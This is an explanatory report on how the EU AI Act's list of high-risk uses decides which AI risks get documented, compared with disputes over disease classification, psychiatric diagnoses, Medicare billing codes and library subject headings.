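# How regulatory task taxonomies decide which AI risks become visible

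## What is a task taxonomy, and how does it make a risk visible?

A task taxonomy is a list of tasks or uses, such as screening job applicants or scoring loans, that determines which duties a rule places on the AI systems meant for them. Laws on artificial intelligence often begin with such a list. The best-known one is in the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024. Annex III of the Act lists uses that make a system "high-risk", the class with the Act's main duties.

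In this report, a risk is visible when some rule requires someone to record, report or inspect it. A software company might build a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, into a product that ranks job applicants, and sell the product to an employer. The same model might also run a chatbot that gives a woman advice about her health. Ranking applicants is a listed use, so the Act obliges the company (from a date that lawmakers have since postponed) to write down the risks and keep the file ready for officials. Advising the woman usually isn't a listed use, in which case the Act doesn't require such a file, even though bad health advice may well do as much harm as a bad ranking.

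The contrast depends on a few legal terms, whose current wording is in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act. The provider is the party that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer is the party that uses the system in its own work. This definition excludes personal, non-professional use, so it covers the employer but not the woman awake at night. A system's intended purpose is the use that the provider states in its instructions, marketing and technical documents. A general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many systems. The Act does not define an AI agent, which here means a system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing actions and using tools with limited human direction.

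### From a category to an inspector

A task in a listed category triggers a duty, and fulfilling that duty produces a record. Someone counts the records, and the counts help determine where inspectors go and what gets a budget. A risk can be missed at any of these steps.

Hospitals had a version of this chain long before AI laws did. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of classification systems in daily use, followed a group of nursing researchers at the University of Iowa who drew up a list of 336 nursing interventions, each with a label, a definition and a set of activities. Until then, much of what nurses did went unrecorded in the medical record, and hospitals usually included its cost in the price of the bed. "We were just thrown in with the cost of the room," one nurse said. Without names for this work, nurses couldn't record it and hospitals couldn't calculate its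 cost. The Iowa group hoped that naming interventions would let hospitals work out what nursing cost and what resources it needed. They also knew the danger that managers who could see a task could time it and give it to lower-paid staff.

In the AI Act, the chain starts with the provider, because the provider's documents define the intended purpose. The company with the ranking product advertises it for recruitment, which puts it on the list. Suppose a manager pastes forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks for the best five. The applicants face much the same risk, but the chatbot's documents don't mention hiring, so the risk can be missed before any duty exists.

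Where a duty does exist, it covers only some risks. The provider of a high-risk system must run a documented process for finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life. But in Osborne Clarke's text, that process concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or development, or by supplying adequate technical information. If machine ranking slowly damaged a whole trade in a way that no redesign would fix, this article would not require the provider to document the damage. A provider may also conclude that its listed system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. It must then document that judgement and register the system, which leaves a less detailed record.

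In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the AI Omnibus, amended the AI Act to postpone the high-risk duties for Annex III uses. The online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* gives the delay as 16 months, and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the areas affected. As of December 2026, therefore, even the ranking product does not yet require a risk file. The chain in the AI Act has largely yet to take effect, so claims about how it will work rest on the legal text and on older cases like the nurses'.

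A record can also leave out what matters. Star (2010), in *Residual Categories*, describes an HIV-positive homeless man in San Diego who was prescribed antiretroviral drugs. He sold them to others who had no medical care and used the money to buy food. Health officials knew that such things happened, but their statistics still counted him as a patient under treatment. Similarly, a hiring log might show that a recruiter approved every ranking but omit that she never scrolled past the tenth name.

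Whoever adds up the records has to decide what is too rare to get its own category. Star found that, in the standard classification of occupations for Australia and New Zealand, statisticians put a job under "not elsewhere classified" when too few people hold it. The scheme had 77 of these categories, and the prime minister belonged in one of them. A similar rule for diseases would hide a few cases of bubonic plague, which a public health office would want to know about at once. Some of the worst harms from AI may well be just as rare and serious, and counting is a poor way to find them.

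Counts can also affect what gets added to the list. When the European Commission considers adding a use to Annex III, it must weigh how far that use has already caused harm or serious concern, as shown, for example, by reports and documented allegations to national authorities. Providers of listed systems will have to keep files that can support such a report. For an unlisted use, someone has to gather the evidence on their own initiative, so evidence is hardest to produce for the uses that most need it to be listed. This is an inference from the wording of the Act, not an observed effect, and the Commission could avoid the problem because it may also rely on "other reports". Bowker and Star describe a stronger form of this feedback, which they call convergence, in which people make a classification come true by arranging their work around it. For example, if doctors record only physical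 symptoms and offer only physical treatments, schizophrenia can only look like a chemical imbalance.

*An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) takes from the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin five tasks for any regulator who works by risk: define who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risks, sort them into categories, and tie the categories to institutions and resources. The last task is much of the attraction of this approach, because regulators often have less time and money than their problems require. The AI Act ties categories to institutions by letting public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as the right to non-discrimination, demand the documentation on high-risk systems in Annex III. An equality body could request the documentation on the ranking product, but the same article gives it no such power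 over the chatbot. Reviewing documentation also requires staff. Under the European Union's Omnibus, the Commission should give its AI Office, which enforces parts of the Act, adequate staff and funds, but the ordinary budget procedure determines the amount.

### Why no list fits the world

Bowker and Star define a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things in order to do some kind of work. An ideal system would sort by consistent principles, as a family tree sorts by descent. Its classes would be mutually exclusive, so that each object fit in exactly one box, and it would be complete, with a place for everything in its domain. They studied classifications of diseases, tuberculosis patients, race under apartheid and nursing work, among others. They found no working system that met all three conditions and doubted that any could.

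In practice, people mix classification principles. A library may shelve its books by the Library of Congress scheme but keep rental bestsellers on a separate shelf and lock up expensive volumes. Classes also fail to be exclusive when people disagree about where a case belongs, which in medicine happens most with controversial or stigmatised diseases. Classifications are sometimes incomplete because people suppress a discovery, as when someone finds a new species on a valuable building site and others make sure it goes unreported. Often, though, the reason is practical. Data entry would be unworkable with 20,000 boxes on every form, and the first International Classification of Diseases, the list by which states record causes of death, had some 200 diseases because that was how many fitted on the census sheets of the time.

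The AI Act departs from the ideal in all three ways. It uses two principles, classifying some systems as high-risk because of their use and others because of the regulated product they belong to. The two groups overlap, and the European Union had to settle in the Omnibus which assessment procedure a provider follows when its system falls into both. Lawmakers never aimed for completeness, since the list was meant to leave most systems alone.

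A list can be useful even if its classes overlap or leave gaps. According to ISKO, the International Society for Knowledge Organization, only some theories of classification require classes to be mutually exclusive and jointly exhaustive. The Act's critics would do better to ask who chose the gaps and what they leave out.

### The box marked "other"

Most schemes have a residual category, an "other" or "not elsewhere classified" box for whatever fits no named category. Star defines it as the act of discarding information that someone has deemed irrelevant, useless or outside the purview of the system. That person is usually the designer of the form. Because answers are grouped by what the system doesn't want, very different cases end up in the same box. An "incoherent" survey answer may come from a respondent with Alzheimer's disease, a speaker of another language, or somebody sick of surveys,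 and no one can tell which from the form alone.

Designers know this and try to limit the damage. Bowker and Star found that the International Classification of Diseases uses "not elsewhere classified" throughout the list but never as a top-level heading. This spreads the uncertain cases thinly, so they do not distort the figures for any one disease.

The early years of AIDS show the harm such a box can do. In the late 1970s doctors in San Francisco began to see Kaposi's sarcoma in men who were mostly young and otherwise healthy. Until then, this rare cancer had been known mainly in elderly men of Jewish or Eastern European descent. As cases mounted, one early name for the condition tied it to gay men. Star recounts that patients who did not fit the name, including recipients of blood transfusions and health care workers, stayed "not elsewhere categorized" for several years. She also notes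 that being counted could be dangerous. Insurers could not lawfully discriminate by sexual preference, so they profiled by age, marital status and neighbourhood, and a single man in the Castro district might be left without health cover.

A task taxonomy for AI can hide more than a medical one. Statisticians who file the prime minister under "not elsewhere classified" still count one person there, and if such a category grows, somebody may notice the total and investigate. In the AI Act, the remaining category is what Fry describes as the "minimal" risk class, which the Act leaves unregulated. A system in that class need not appear on any form, so there is no total to prompt an investigation.

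### Unlisted does not mean unknown, or lawful

Other laws can make visible some of what the list omits. The woman's late-night worry is personal data, and the Act leaves European data protection law in place, along with the rules on consumer protection and product safety. The chatbot's provider may therefore owe records to another authority under one of those laws. By the definition given above, part of the risk is then visible, though to different officials and for different reasons. A privacy expert may inspect how the company stores the conversation but have no mandate to assess whether the advice was good.

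People also find harms that no official was looking for. San Francisco's blood banks refused for years to screen for HIV, which kept another category off their labels. Bowker and Star draw their account of this refusal and its many casualties from a 1987 book by the journalist Randy Shilts. Activist groups such as ACT UP took their demands for research directly to scientists and drug companies. Victims can also sue, even if their injury is not on any list. All of these depend on somebody noticing the harm, usually after it has happened, and having the time or anger to pursue it, whereas a listed category makes the provider responsible for looking for it beforehand.

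"Nudification" apps, which turn ordinary pictures of real people into sexual ones, went through both stages. The AI Act's original list of banned practices did not name them. In July 2026 the European Union added a ban, citing the widespread use of AI systems that make intimate images without consent. Lawmakers acknowledged that the conduct might already break criminal law, and they left in place victims' remedies under national law for violations of privacy and dignity. The harm was therefore well known, and in some places punishable, before it had its own category. The ban added an obligation that applies before there is a victim. Providers may not market a system without reasonable safeguards if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

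## What do disputes over medical classification show?

The International Classification of Diseases (ICD) began as an attempt to compare causes of death between countries. Some thought comparison was hopeless because doctors called diseases whatever they liked, but in 1853 a statistical congress in Brussels asked William Farr, who compiled England's mortality statistics, and Marc d'Espine of Geneva to draft a common list. According to Moriyama, Loy and Robb-Smith's *History of the Statistical Classification of Diseases and Causes of Death* (2011), the two could not agree and submitted separate lists. Farr arranged many diseases by the part of the body they attack. D'Espine objected that this would scatter tuberculosis and syphilis across several headings and break up their totals.

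In 1893, Jacques Bertillon, head of statistics for the city of Paris, produced the list that countries finally adopted. It came in versions of 44, 99 and 161 conditions, so that offices could choose different levels of detail and still compare their figures. Bertillon mostly followed Farr's arrangement but kept tuberculosis together. Infectious or common diseases got their own lines, and the rest were grouped as "other diseases of" some organ. Farr had likewise given no line to diseases that were rare in England. That was reasonable for counting English deaths, but by 1909 Bertillon's list was also used in Japan, Egypt and British India.

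### One death, one cause

A list of diseases isn't enough to classify a death when the certificate names two of them. Statisticians wanted the number of causes to equal the number of dead, so the clerk had to pick one. In 1900 Bertillon offered five rules for choosing. If a child died with measles and bronchopneumonia, the clerk should write measles, because the pneumonia was a common complication of it. If one of the two diseases was infectious, the clerk should prefer it, since such figures were "particularly interesting to the sanitarian". With this rule, Bertillon openly favoured the needs of one user of the statistics, the public health officer.

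National offices adapted these rules as they pleased. By 1914 the US Census Bureau had compiled an index of thousands of rulings on which of two causes should take precedence. Around 1930 it sent 1,032 certificates, each naming several conditions, to statistical offices abroad, and 18 countries sent back their choices. On average they agreed on the main cause 57.5% of the time. A difference between two countries' death rates from a particular cause could therefore be partly due to how their clerks chose the main cause.

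In 1948 the ICD's sixth revision required clerks to count the underlying cause of death, meaning the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to it. The new World Health Organization (WHO) made this common rule binding on its members. If a man with diabetes dies of a heart attack brought on by narrowed arteries, the doctor writes "heart attack" on the top line of the certificate and the narrowed arteries on the line below. The diabetes goes in a separate part for conditions that contributed to the death but were not part of the chain. The clerk normally takes the lowest line of the chain, so the man counts as a death from heart disease. If the doctor's chain makes no medical sense, further rules let the clerk choose another cause. Moriyama and colleagues cite an American study in which the official cause matched the doctor's lowest line about 80% of the time.

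*Garbage codes in the Norwegian Cause of Death Registry 1996–2019* (2022) gives a good argument for the rule. The underlying cause is the most informative one for prevention, because breaking a chain at its start prevents everything that follows. But the rule leaves the man's diabetes out of the main statistics, as it does for many other people. Moriyama and colleagues report that diabetes was the underlying cause of 64,751 deaths in the United States in 1993, while 202,322 death certificates mentioned it somewhere. A separate survey suggested that about 411,000 of the people who died that year had had the disease. These figures measure different things, and the certificate was never meant to show how many dying people had diabetes. Still, an official who planned a budget from the first figure alone would be planning for about a sixth of the people who had the disease when they died.

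The loss varies by disease. Cancer was the underlying cause on 92% of the American death certificates that mentioned it in 1993. The share was about a third for diabetes and 8% for high blood pressure. The rule works well for diseases that cause death on their own, but it often omits those that contribute to deaths from other causes. *Are contributory causes of death in part 2 of the death certificate* (2025) puts the overall loss at nearly 70% of the conditions on American death records and 74% in Czechia. Since 1968 the United States has also kept computer files of every condition on every certificate, so researchers who know to look can recover much of what the main tables omit.

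### Garbage codes

Sometimes even the single cause that is kept is close to worthless. In 1996 the health researchers Christopher Murray and Alan Lopez introduced the term "garbage codes" for ICD codes that are useless for public health analysis. "Heart failure" and "septicaemia", for instance, describe the last stage of many different illnesses. *Algorithms for enhancing public health utility of national causes-of-death data* (2010) explains that the ICD contains such codes because clinics use the same list to record visits. Chest pain, for example, is a good reason to see a doctor, even though it does little to explain a death.

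In the United States, 9.9% of deaths coded under the ICD's tenth revision had garbage codes, according to *Improving the usefulness of US mortality data* (2016). The share was 5.3% among people aged 15 to 19 and 14% among children under five. The problem is larger where doctors have less information. *Estimating cause-specific mortality in Madagascar* (2019) examined death registers from the capital, Antananarivo, for 1976 to 2015. Of all deaths, 23.8% had a code from the vaguest class and another 7.6% had one from the next vaguest. Together, the two classes accounted for 51% of deaths at age 70 or older. "Senility" alone accounted for 3% of the city's deaths.

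Some garbage codes are more informative than others. *Public health utility of cause of death data* (2021) points out that a death from "unspecified stroke" has only a short list of possible underlying causes, whereas one from "sepsis" could have hundreds. The least informative is the code for "other ill-defined" causes, which *A composite metric for assessing data on mortality and causes of death* (2014) calls "effectively useless for public policy". Researchers redistribute these deaths among the likelier causes, which improves the totals but makes part of each one an estimate.

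A garbage code on a death certificate can be mistaken for a cause of death, unlike a blank space. Heart failure and cardiac arrest, for example, describe how someone died rather than why. In 1993, about 1.16 million American death certificates mentioned a disease of the heart. When Moriyama and colleagues removed those that gave only heart failure or cardiac arrest, about 878,000 remained. Taking the first figure at face value would have overestimated heart disease by about a third.

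### How psychiatrists removed a diagnosis in 1973

Clerks argue about which category a death belongs in, but the best-known disputes over the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's manual, were about whether a category should exist.

The first edition of the DSM, psychiatry's diagnostic manual, listed homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance" in 1952, and the second listed it as a "sexual deviation" in 1968. The evidence for these classifications came largely from people who had sought treatment and, in some studies, from prisoners. Drescher (2015), in *Out of DSM*, contrasts this with research on people who were not patients. Alfred Kinsey's surveys of thousands of Americans found homosexuality to be much more common than psychiatrists believed, although later estimates are lower. In the late 1950s the psychologist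 Evelyn Hooker compared psychological test results from 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men and found no more signs of disturbance among the gay men. Psychiatrists mostly ignored this work.

Gay activists made the American Psychiatric Association examine its classification of homosexuality as a mental disorder. They disrupted its annual meetings in 1970 and 1971, and the association responded by giving them panels. At the 1972 meeting John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist, spoke in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous", because being recognised could have ended his career.

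The studies alone could not settle the matter, because psychiatrists had no agreed definition of a mental disorder. If any departure from heterosexual development was an illness, a healthy test result proved nothing. The psychiatrist Robert Spitzer, who led a subcommittee on the question, reviewed the recognised disorders and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or a general impairment in social functioning, whereas homosexuality did not. Under that definition, Hooker's 30 men counted as evidence. The association's committee on diagnoses accepted the argument, other committees reviewed it, and on 15 December 1973 the trustees voted to remove the diagnosis.

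Psychoanalysts who disagreed petitioned for a referendum of the members. About 10,000 voted, and 58% upheld the trustees. Opponents have complained ever since that a vote cannot decide science, though Drescher notes that their own side asked for one. The dates suggest that both politics and science influenced the decision. Hooker's study had been in print for well over a decade before anyone in authority acted on it, and Zachar and Kendler (2012), in *The removal of pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*, find that no single discovery prompted the change. The protests explain why the committee took up the question when it did, but without the studies it would have had much less to put in its report.

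The immediate change for gay people was smaller than the headlines implied. The association replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", which applied to people who were distressed by their attraction to their own sex and wanted to change. In 1975, a gay man therefore had a disorder only if he was unhappy about being gay, even if that was perhaps because of how his family treated him. The new category made therapies that tried to make people heterosexual seem more legitimate, and presumably helped insurers justify paying for them. Critics asked whether short people who were unhappy about their height were mentally ill too, but a renamed version of the category lasted until 1987.

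The later effects were larger but are harder to trace. Drescher argues that the decision took a medical excuse for discrimination away from governments, armies and schools, and connects it with the repeal of sodomy laws and the arrival of same-sex marriage. The first claim is plausible, but the legal changes came through decades of court cases and elections, and nobody can say how much the manual contributed. The effect within psychiatry was more direct, as attention moved from what causes homosexuality to what gay patients need.

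### How veterans gained a diagnosis in 1980

Seven years later, in 1980, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) entered the DSM's third edition after a long campaign for its inclusion by Vietnam veterans and Holocaust survivors. PTSD is a lasting condition that can follow a terrifying event, with symptoms such as nightmares and flashbacks. *The Traumatic Event in the Age of PTSD* (2026) retells the history of the campaign. Psychiatrists in the United States and West Germany had been reluctant to accept the war or the Holocaust as a direct cause of their patients' suffering. Some West German psychiatrists looked for the cause in survivors' childhoods instead. Survivors fought for compensation in German courts, in some cases for decades. In 1963 the psychoanalyst Kurt Eissler asked bitterly how many of their own children a person had to lose to murder, without showing symptoms, to count as normal.

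The new diagnosis addressed this by including an outside event in its definition. *Development of the new CPTSD diagnosis for ICD-11* (2021) describes this as new for a manual of mental disorders and attributes the decision to a political negotiation. Veterans campaigned for the diagnosis, as did the women's movement on behalf of victims of domestic and sexual violence, and the government's veterans' hospitals had many traumatised men to care for. As in 1973, research accompanied the political pressure, above all the psychiatrist Mardi Horowitz's clinical descriptions of how people respond to extreme stress.

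Recognition of trauma had practical value for veterans. Earlier generations had often dismissed traumatised soldiers as cowards or deserters. *Trauma freed of the concept of determinism* (2025) describes how acceptance of trauma became a basis for benefits and financial compensation. A veteran with the diagnosis could ask for treatment for harm the war had done to him without having to defend his character. The diagnosis also made it possible to count cases. In 1988 a report to Congress, based on a sample of 1,200 veterans, estimated that 15% of those who had seen combat currently had PTSD and that 30% had had it at some time. *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder among Survivors of the September 11, 2001* (2020) calls the report controversial. There could have been no such controversy in 1975, because there was no official diagnosis to count.

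Gay activists wanted a diagnosis removed and veterans wanted one added because a diagnosis had different consequences for each group. It brought gay men stigma and treatment that many did not want, while it brought veterans care and money. Some early gay organisations, however, had accepted the illness label because they preferred it to being called immoral.

### People who respond to their category

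The philosopher Ian Hacking explained such cases as "looping effects". When experts describe a kind of person, the people described and those around them learn of the description and begin to act or understand themselves differently. The description then no longer quite fits, so the experts revise it, and the process starts again. Hacking's main example was multiple personality, a diagnosis that spread in the United States from the 1970s. In his essay *Making Up People* (2006), he wrote that the first patients had two or three personalities and that within a decade the average was 17.

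The campaign of 1970 to 1973 fits this account because people whom psychiatrists had classified as ill rejected the classification and got it changed. PTSD may fit too, if a veteran who learns the diagnosis's name starts to see his bad nights as symptoms and reports them to a doctor.

However, the idea is hard to test. If a diagnosis becomes more common after experts name it, the people may have changed, or doctors may have started to notice unchanged people or to record them differently. Any of these could explain the rise in patients with 17 personalities, or a rise in PTSD. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need a case in which they can observe the label and the patient separately.

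### When the label decides the payment

American hospital billing is one such case. Since 1984 Medicare, the public health insurance that mainly covers older Americans, has paid hospitals a fixed sum for each admission, whatever the treatment costs. The sum depends on which of roughly 500 "diagnosis-related groups" the patient belongs to, and the hospital's own staff choose the group.

Many of these groups came in pairs. Until 1988, the better-paid group for an irregular heartbeat was for patients who had complications or were over 69, and the other was for younger patients without complications. Officials dropped the age criterion after finding that age alone added only about 4% to hospital charges, while complications added 30%. The recalculated payments rose by 11.3% on average for the better-paid groups and fell by 6.2% for the lower-paid groups, so hospitals had more to gain from reporting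 a complication.

Dafny (2003), in *How Do Hospitals Respond to Price Changes?*, used this as a natural experiment, with a 20% sample of Medicare admissions from 1985 to 1991. The study compared pairs in which the payment gap had widened a lot with pairs in which it had widened less, across 93 pairs in all. A simple before-and-after comparison would have been misleading because many older patients were now supposed to move to the lower group. Recorded complications increased most where the gap had grown most, and there was no obvious reason to expect that pattern if patients were simply getting sicker. The wider gap raised the share of patients with a recorded complication by an estimated 1.5 percentage points among those under 70 and 2.2 points among older patients. These small shifts were worth $330 million to $425 million a year to the hospitals.

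Dafny then checked whether patients' treatment had changed along with their codes, and found that hospitals had mainly changed the coding. Patients in the affected groups did not stay longer, have more operations, spend more days in intensive care or die less often than one would expect from the payment changes for other groups. Spending did rise somewhat for groups in which most admissions were planned. Hospitals seem to have spread the extra money over all their patients.

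Moving patients into better-paid groups in this way is called upcoding, and some hospitals did more of it than others. *Are For-Profit Hospitals Really Different?* (Silverman and Skinner, 2001) examines pneumonia and a group of other respiratory infections that doctors often find hard to tell apart from it. Hospitals were paid about $2,000 more for the second group. Between 1989 and 1996, the share of these patients in the most expensive group rose by 10 percentage points at hospitals that stayed non-profit, by 23 at those that stayed for-profit and by 37 at those that converted to for-profit status. Sicker patients are a weak explanation for the rise, because death rates were falling over the period and upcoding dropped significantly after 1996, when lawsuits and bad publicity had made it riskier. The study can't rule that explanation out, since it had no sudden rule change to use as a test.

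*Regulatory Exploitation and the Market for Corporate Control* (Dafny and Dranove, 2006) found that hospitals with more unused room to upcode were more likely to have their management replaced by a for-profit team. Managers may have lost their jobs for passing up the extra revenue, in which case the incentive to upcode affected who ran hospitals as well as what their clerks recorded.

Some of the new codes were probably accurate. Before 1988 a hospital gained nothing by recording a complication in a 75-year-old, who was already in the better-paid group, so part of the later rise may reflect more accurate recording. Newer figures are also ambiguous. Medical Economics' *Are hospitals upcoding patients to boost revenue* reports a RAND study of five American states, in which an additional 27% of discharges for heart failure and shock were upcoded in 2019 compared with 2011. The article adds that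 a higher code can be either fraud or a fair description of a sick patient.

### From patients to products

The intended purpose in the EU's AI Act resembles the lowest line of the death certificate, because one party writes it and most of what follows depends on it. The doctor who signs a certificate usually gains nothing from choosing one disease over another, but an AI provider, like the hospital, has a financial stake in the wording. The hospital earned more from the upper group, whereas a place on the Act's list brings a provider costs and paperwork, so one should expect providers to favor lower-risk classifications.

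AI companies also have more room than hospitals had to influence how their work is classified. They can redesign a product to fit a category, while a hospital cannot change which disease a patient has. A clerk who billed bronchitis as a heart transplant would have to falsify the chart, and an auditor could read it. The company from the previous section, whose software ranks job applicants, could keep the software as it is and advertise it as a tool for "organising" applications. It could sell a general writing assistant and leave employers to ask for the ranking themselves. Or it could remove the ranking altogether. Removing it may well make applicants safer, and in that case the category has done some good without producing any documents. Changing the advertising alters only the label, but it would reduce the number of products on the list by one, just as removing the ranking would.

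Looping applies to AI programs in an altered form. A program doesn't know its category, but the people who build it do, and they can change it in response. The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi made a similar point against Hacking in 2010, arguing that categories can also change nonhuman things once people act on them. Dog breeds are one example.

Pressure from the people affected may work less well for AI risks than it did for medical classification. Gay activists and veterans knew what had happened to them and could find one another. A job applicant whom software ranks 212th may never learn that software was involved, let alone find others it ranked. Applicants who don't know can't protest, so regulators, researchers and journalists have to notice the problem.

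Regulators could use Dafny's method to check whether anything besides the label changed when a product left the AI Act's list. Dafny could do this because Medicare had a record of every admission in both the upper and the lower group. Regulators would have detailed files on the products that stayed on the list, but at most a short registration for those that left.

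## What do disputes over library classification show?

Statisticians want one cause for each death, and Medicare wanted one payment group for each admission. Librarians have the same problem when a book is about more than one thing, and they have two tools for it. One is a shelf scheme, such as the Dewey Decimal Classification, which the American librarian Melvil Dewey first published in 1876. A cataloguer gives each book a single number that fixes its place on the shelf, because the book can stand in only one spot. The other tool is a list of subject headings, which are standard phrases that cataloguers add to a book's catalogue record. One record can have several. GPO's *Discontinuing Use of the Subject Headings “Aliens” and “Illegal Aliens”*, a notice from the US Government Publishing Office, includes a report on estimating the legal status of foreign-born people. The report's record has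 the headings "Noncitizens" and "Illegal immigration", so a reader can find it under either one.

*Browsing through Bias* (Howard and Knowlton, 2018) points out that researchers in African American studies who browse the shelves have to look in many places, because their field crosses the disciplines by which the Library of Congress arranges its books. Faceted schemes, which describe a book by several independent attributes, ease the problem in the catalogue, but librarians still have to choose one shelf for each copy.

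### Dewey's religion class

Dewey divided each of his ten main classes, including religion, into ten divisions. In Fulton County Library System's *200s*, the 210s cover the philosophy and theory of religion, the 220s cover the Bible, the 230s to the 280s cover Christianity, and the 290s cover "Other religions". Seven of the ten religion divisions therefore went to the Bible and Christianity. In Moody Bible Institute's *200-299 (Religion) Dewey Decimal Guide*, Judaism has the single number 296, and Islam shares 297 with the Bábí and Bahá'í faiths.

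Dewey numbers are decimals, so the editors can fit in any religion by adding digits, but a religion added this way gets a longer number and a less prominent place. Methodist churches are at 287, while Shinto is at 299.561 in the *Dewey Religion Browser*, an online tool from OCLC, the library cooperative that owns the scheme. A small library that cut its labels to three digits would put Shinto and Taoism together at 299, while Methodist churches would keep their own number.

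Dewey drafted the scheme while working in the library of Amherst College, which then had a strong Christian outlook. Such a library presumably owned far more books on Christianity than on everything in the 290s, so the division may have described its shelves fairly, much as William Farr's list of diseases suited English deaths. The division suits other places less well, and doc.surf's *Dewey Decimal Classification* reports that 200,000 libraries in at least 135 countries use Dewey.

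The classification also puts some Christian denominations in a leftover category. Within the 280s, which cover denominations, 289 is for "other" denominations, and 289.9 is for those that the editors did not think deserved their own number even there. Pentecostalism, a movement with hundreds of millions of followers, is in this last group, which *Sociohistorical Recommendations for the Reclassification of Pentecostalism* calls "twice-othered".

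Later editors reassigned the numbers 201 to 209 from general topics in Christianity to religion as a whole, but left most of the class as it was. OCLC's *200 Religion Class* offers an alternative order by period and region, beginning with prehistoric religions, with the stated purpose of reducing Christian bias. It is optional, probably because a new standard order would require libraries to relabel and move their books, though some have chosen to do so. Wartburg College's *Reclassifying the 200s* (2022) announced a summer project to rearrange a section that the college's librarians found "extremely Christian-centric". Nearly 150 years after Dewey's first edition, though, libraries still get something close to the old allocation by default.

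### Whose words go in the catalogue?

Catalogues have plenty of room for subject headings, so arguments about them have mostly been about wording. In 1951 David Haykin, who ran subject cataloguing at the Library of Congress, wrote that a heading should be the one "which the reader will seek in the catalog". The rule is sensible, but cataloguers have to imagine the reader. In 1977 the librarian Joan Marshall wrote that the reader they seemed to have in mind was American or Western European, Christian, white, heterosexual and male.

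The cataloguer Sanford Berman had made the case in detail in *Prejudices and Antipathies* (1971), which went through the Library's headings about people and proposed remedies. Some complaints were about offensive terms. Berman wrote that "Jewish question" "richly merits deletion". Durusau's *Contra Berman* (2010) quotes this verdict and another on "Yellow peril". Other complaints were about the links between headings. Readers who looked up "Rogues and vagabonds" were also referred to "Gipsies". The list had headings for "Jewish criminals" and "Negro criminals" but no equivalents for other groups, and Berman proposed that the Library either drop such headings or add the missing ones.

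Knowlton (2005), in *Three Decades Since Prejudices and Antipathies*, checked what had become of Berman's 225 suggestions by July 2003. The Library had adopted 39% of them almost exactly and another 24% in part, and had not acted on 36%. It deleted "Jewish question" in 1984. It added headings for Irish American, Italian American and Catholic criminals, and for criminals from several other groups, but none for white criminals. Knowlton counts this among the changes that followed Berman's advice, which seems generous, since the group that cataloguers treated as normal still had no label. The Library also declined to link "Capitalism" to "Poor". The count can't show how much of the change Berman caused, because other librarians were campaigning too, and the move to a computerised catalogue in 1986 made changes much easier.

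Hope Olson, a scholar of library science, argued in *The Power to Name* (2002) that anyone who builds a universal vocabulary has to imagine a single public for it, and that people outside that public end up under names others chose for them. In an earlier article, which Knowlton quotes, she wrote of "the exclusionary cultural supremacy of the mainstream patriarchal, Euro-settler culture". If Olson is right, the Library could have adopted all 225 of Berman's suggestions without solving this problem. But her claim is harder to check than Berman's, because counting revised headings would not settle it.

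The librarian Seymour Lubetzky called Berman's book "emotional, bitter and misplaced" for finding politics in a technical question. Other opponents replied that biased headings only reflected biased books, or that nobody had time to retype the cards. The best defence of the headings is that libraries share them. Everybody's Libraries, the blog of a librarian who runs an online book catalogue, explains that common headings let libraries exchange records, divide up the work of cataloguing and search one another's collections. Few libraries could afford to maintain their own vocabulary.

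These benefits depend on most libraries using the same words and not changing them too often, whether or not the words are neutral. Headings that follow common usage may well be easier to find, but choosing them means treating some people's usage as the common one.

### "Illegal aliens"

The Library of Congress created the heading "Aliens, Illegal" in 1980 and changed it to "Illegal aliens" in 1993. In 2013 Melissa Padilla, a Dartmouth College student who had once been undocumented, found the heading during her research. She told the Los Angeles Times (2016) that a university should be free of "the racist phrases I heard growing up". In 2014 she and other students, with help from Dartmouth's librarians, asked the Library to replace the heading with "Undocumented immigrants".

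The Library of Congress refused to replace "illegal aliens" with "undocumented immigrants", and gave two reasons in a later statement that Taylor (2016) reprinted in full. The first was that the phrases did not mean the same thing, since some people without legal status do not intend to immigrate and many have documents of some kind. That would matter to a careful cataloguer whatever their politics. The second was that *Black's Law Dictionary*, on which the Library relied for legal terms, used "illegal aliens". This put lawyers' usage ahead of that of the people described and of the Associated Press, which had stopped calling people "illegal" in 2013.

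In January 2016 the council of the American Library Association backed the students, and in March the Library reversed its position. It agreed that the heading had become pejorative, but still rejected "Undocumented immigrants". Cataloguers would use two headings together, "Noncitizens" and "Unauthorized immigration", so that the second described an act instead of a person. The Library also planned to retire the older heading "Aliens", which readers misunderstood. Roll Call's *Library of Congress to Stop Using Term ‘Illegal Aliens’* (2016) reported that about 6,900 records would need revision.

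Within weeks Diane Black, a Republican in the House of Representatives, introduced a bill to forbid the change. It soon had 35 co-sponsors, all Republicans, according to C&RL News' *Washington Hotline*. In May four Republican members of Congress wrote to the acting Librarian to demand the old heading back. That same week the Library published its proposal. *Library of Congress Releases Page For the Public to Comment* (Price, 2016) reported that the public could comment until July. In June, before the comment period ended, the House passed a spending bill requiring the Library to keep "Illegal aliens" because the phrase appeared in federal law. The vote was 237 to 170, according to Harvard Gazette's *Harvard Library ends use of subject heading ‘illegal alien’*. Library officials told reporters that lawmakers had never before intervened in a routine cataloguing matter, according to Publishers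 Weekly.

The clause never became law. The final bill required only that the Library publish its procedure for changing headings. Yet the Library left the heading in place for five more years. Columbia University Libraries' *On Outdated and Harmful Language in Library of Congress Subject Headings* (2021) points out that Congress controls the Library's funding and that the Librarian serves at the president's pleasure, which is probably enough to explain the delay.

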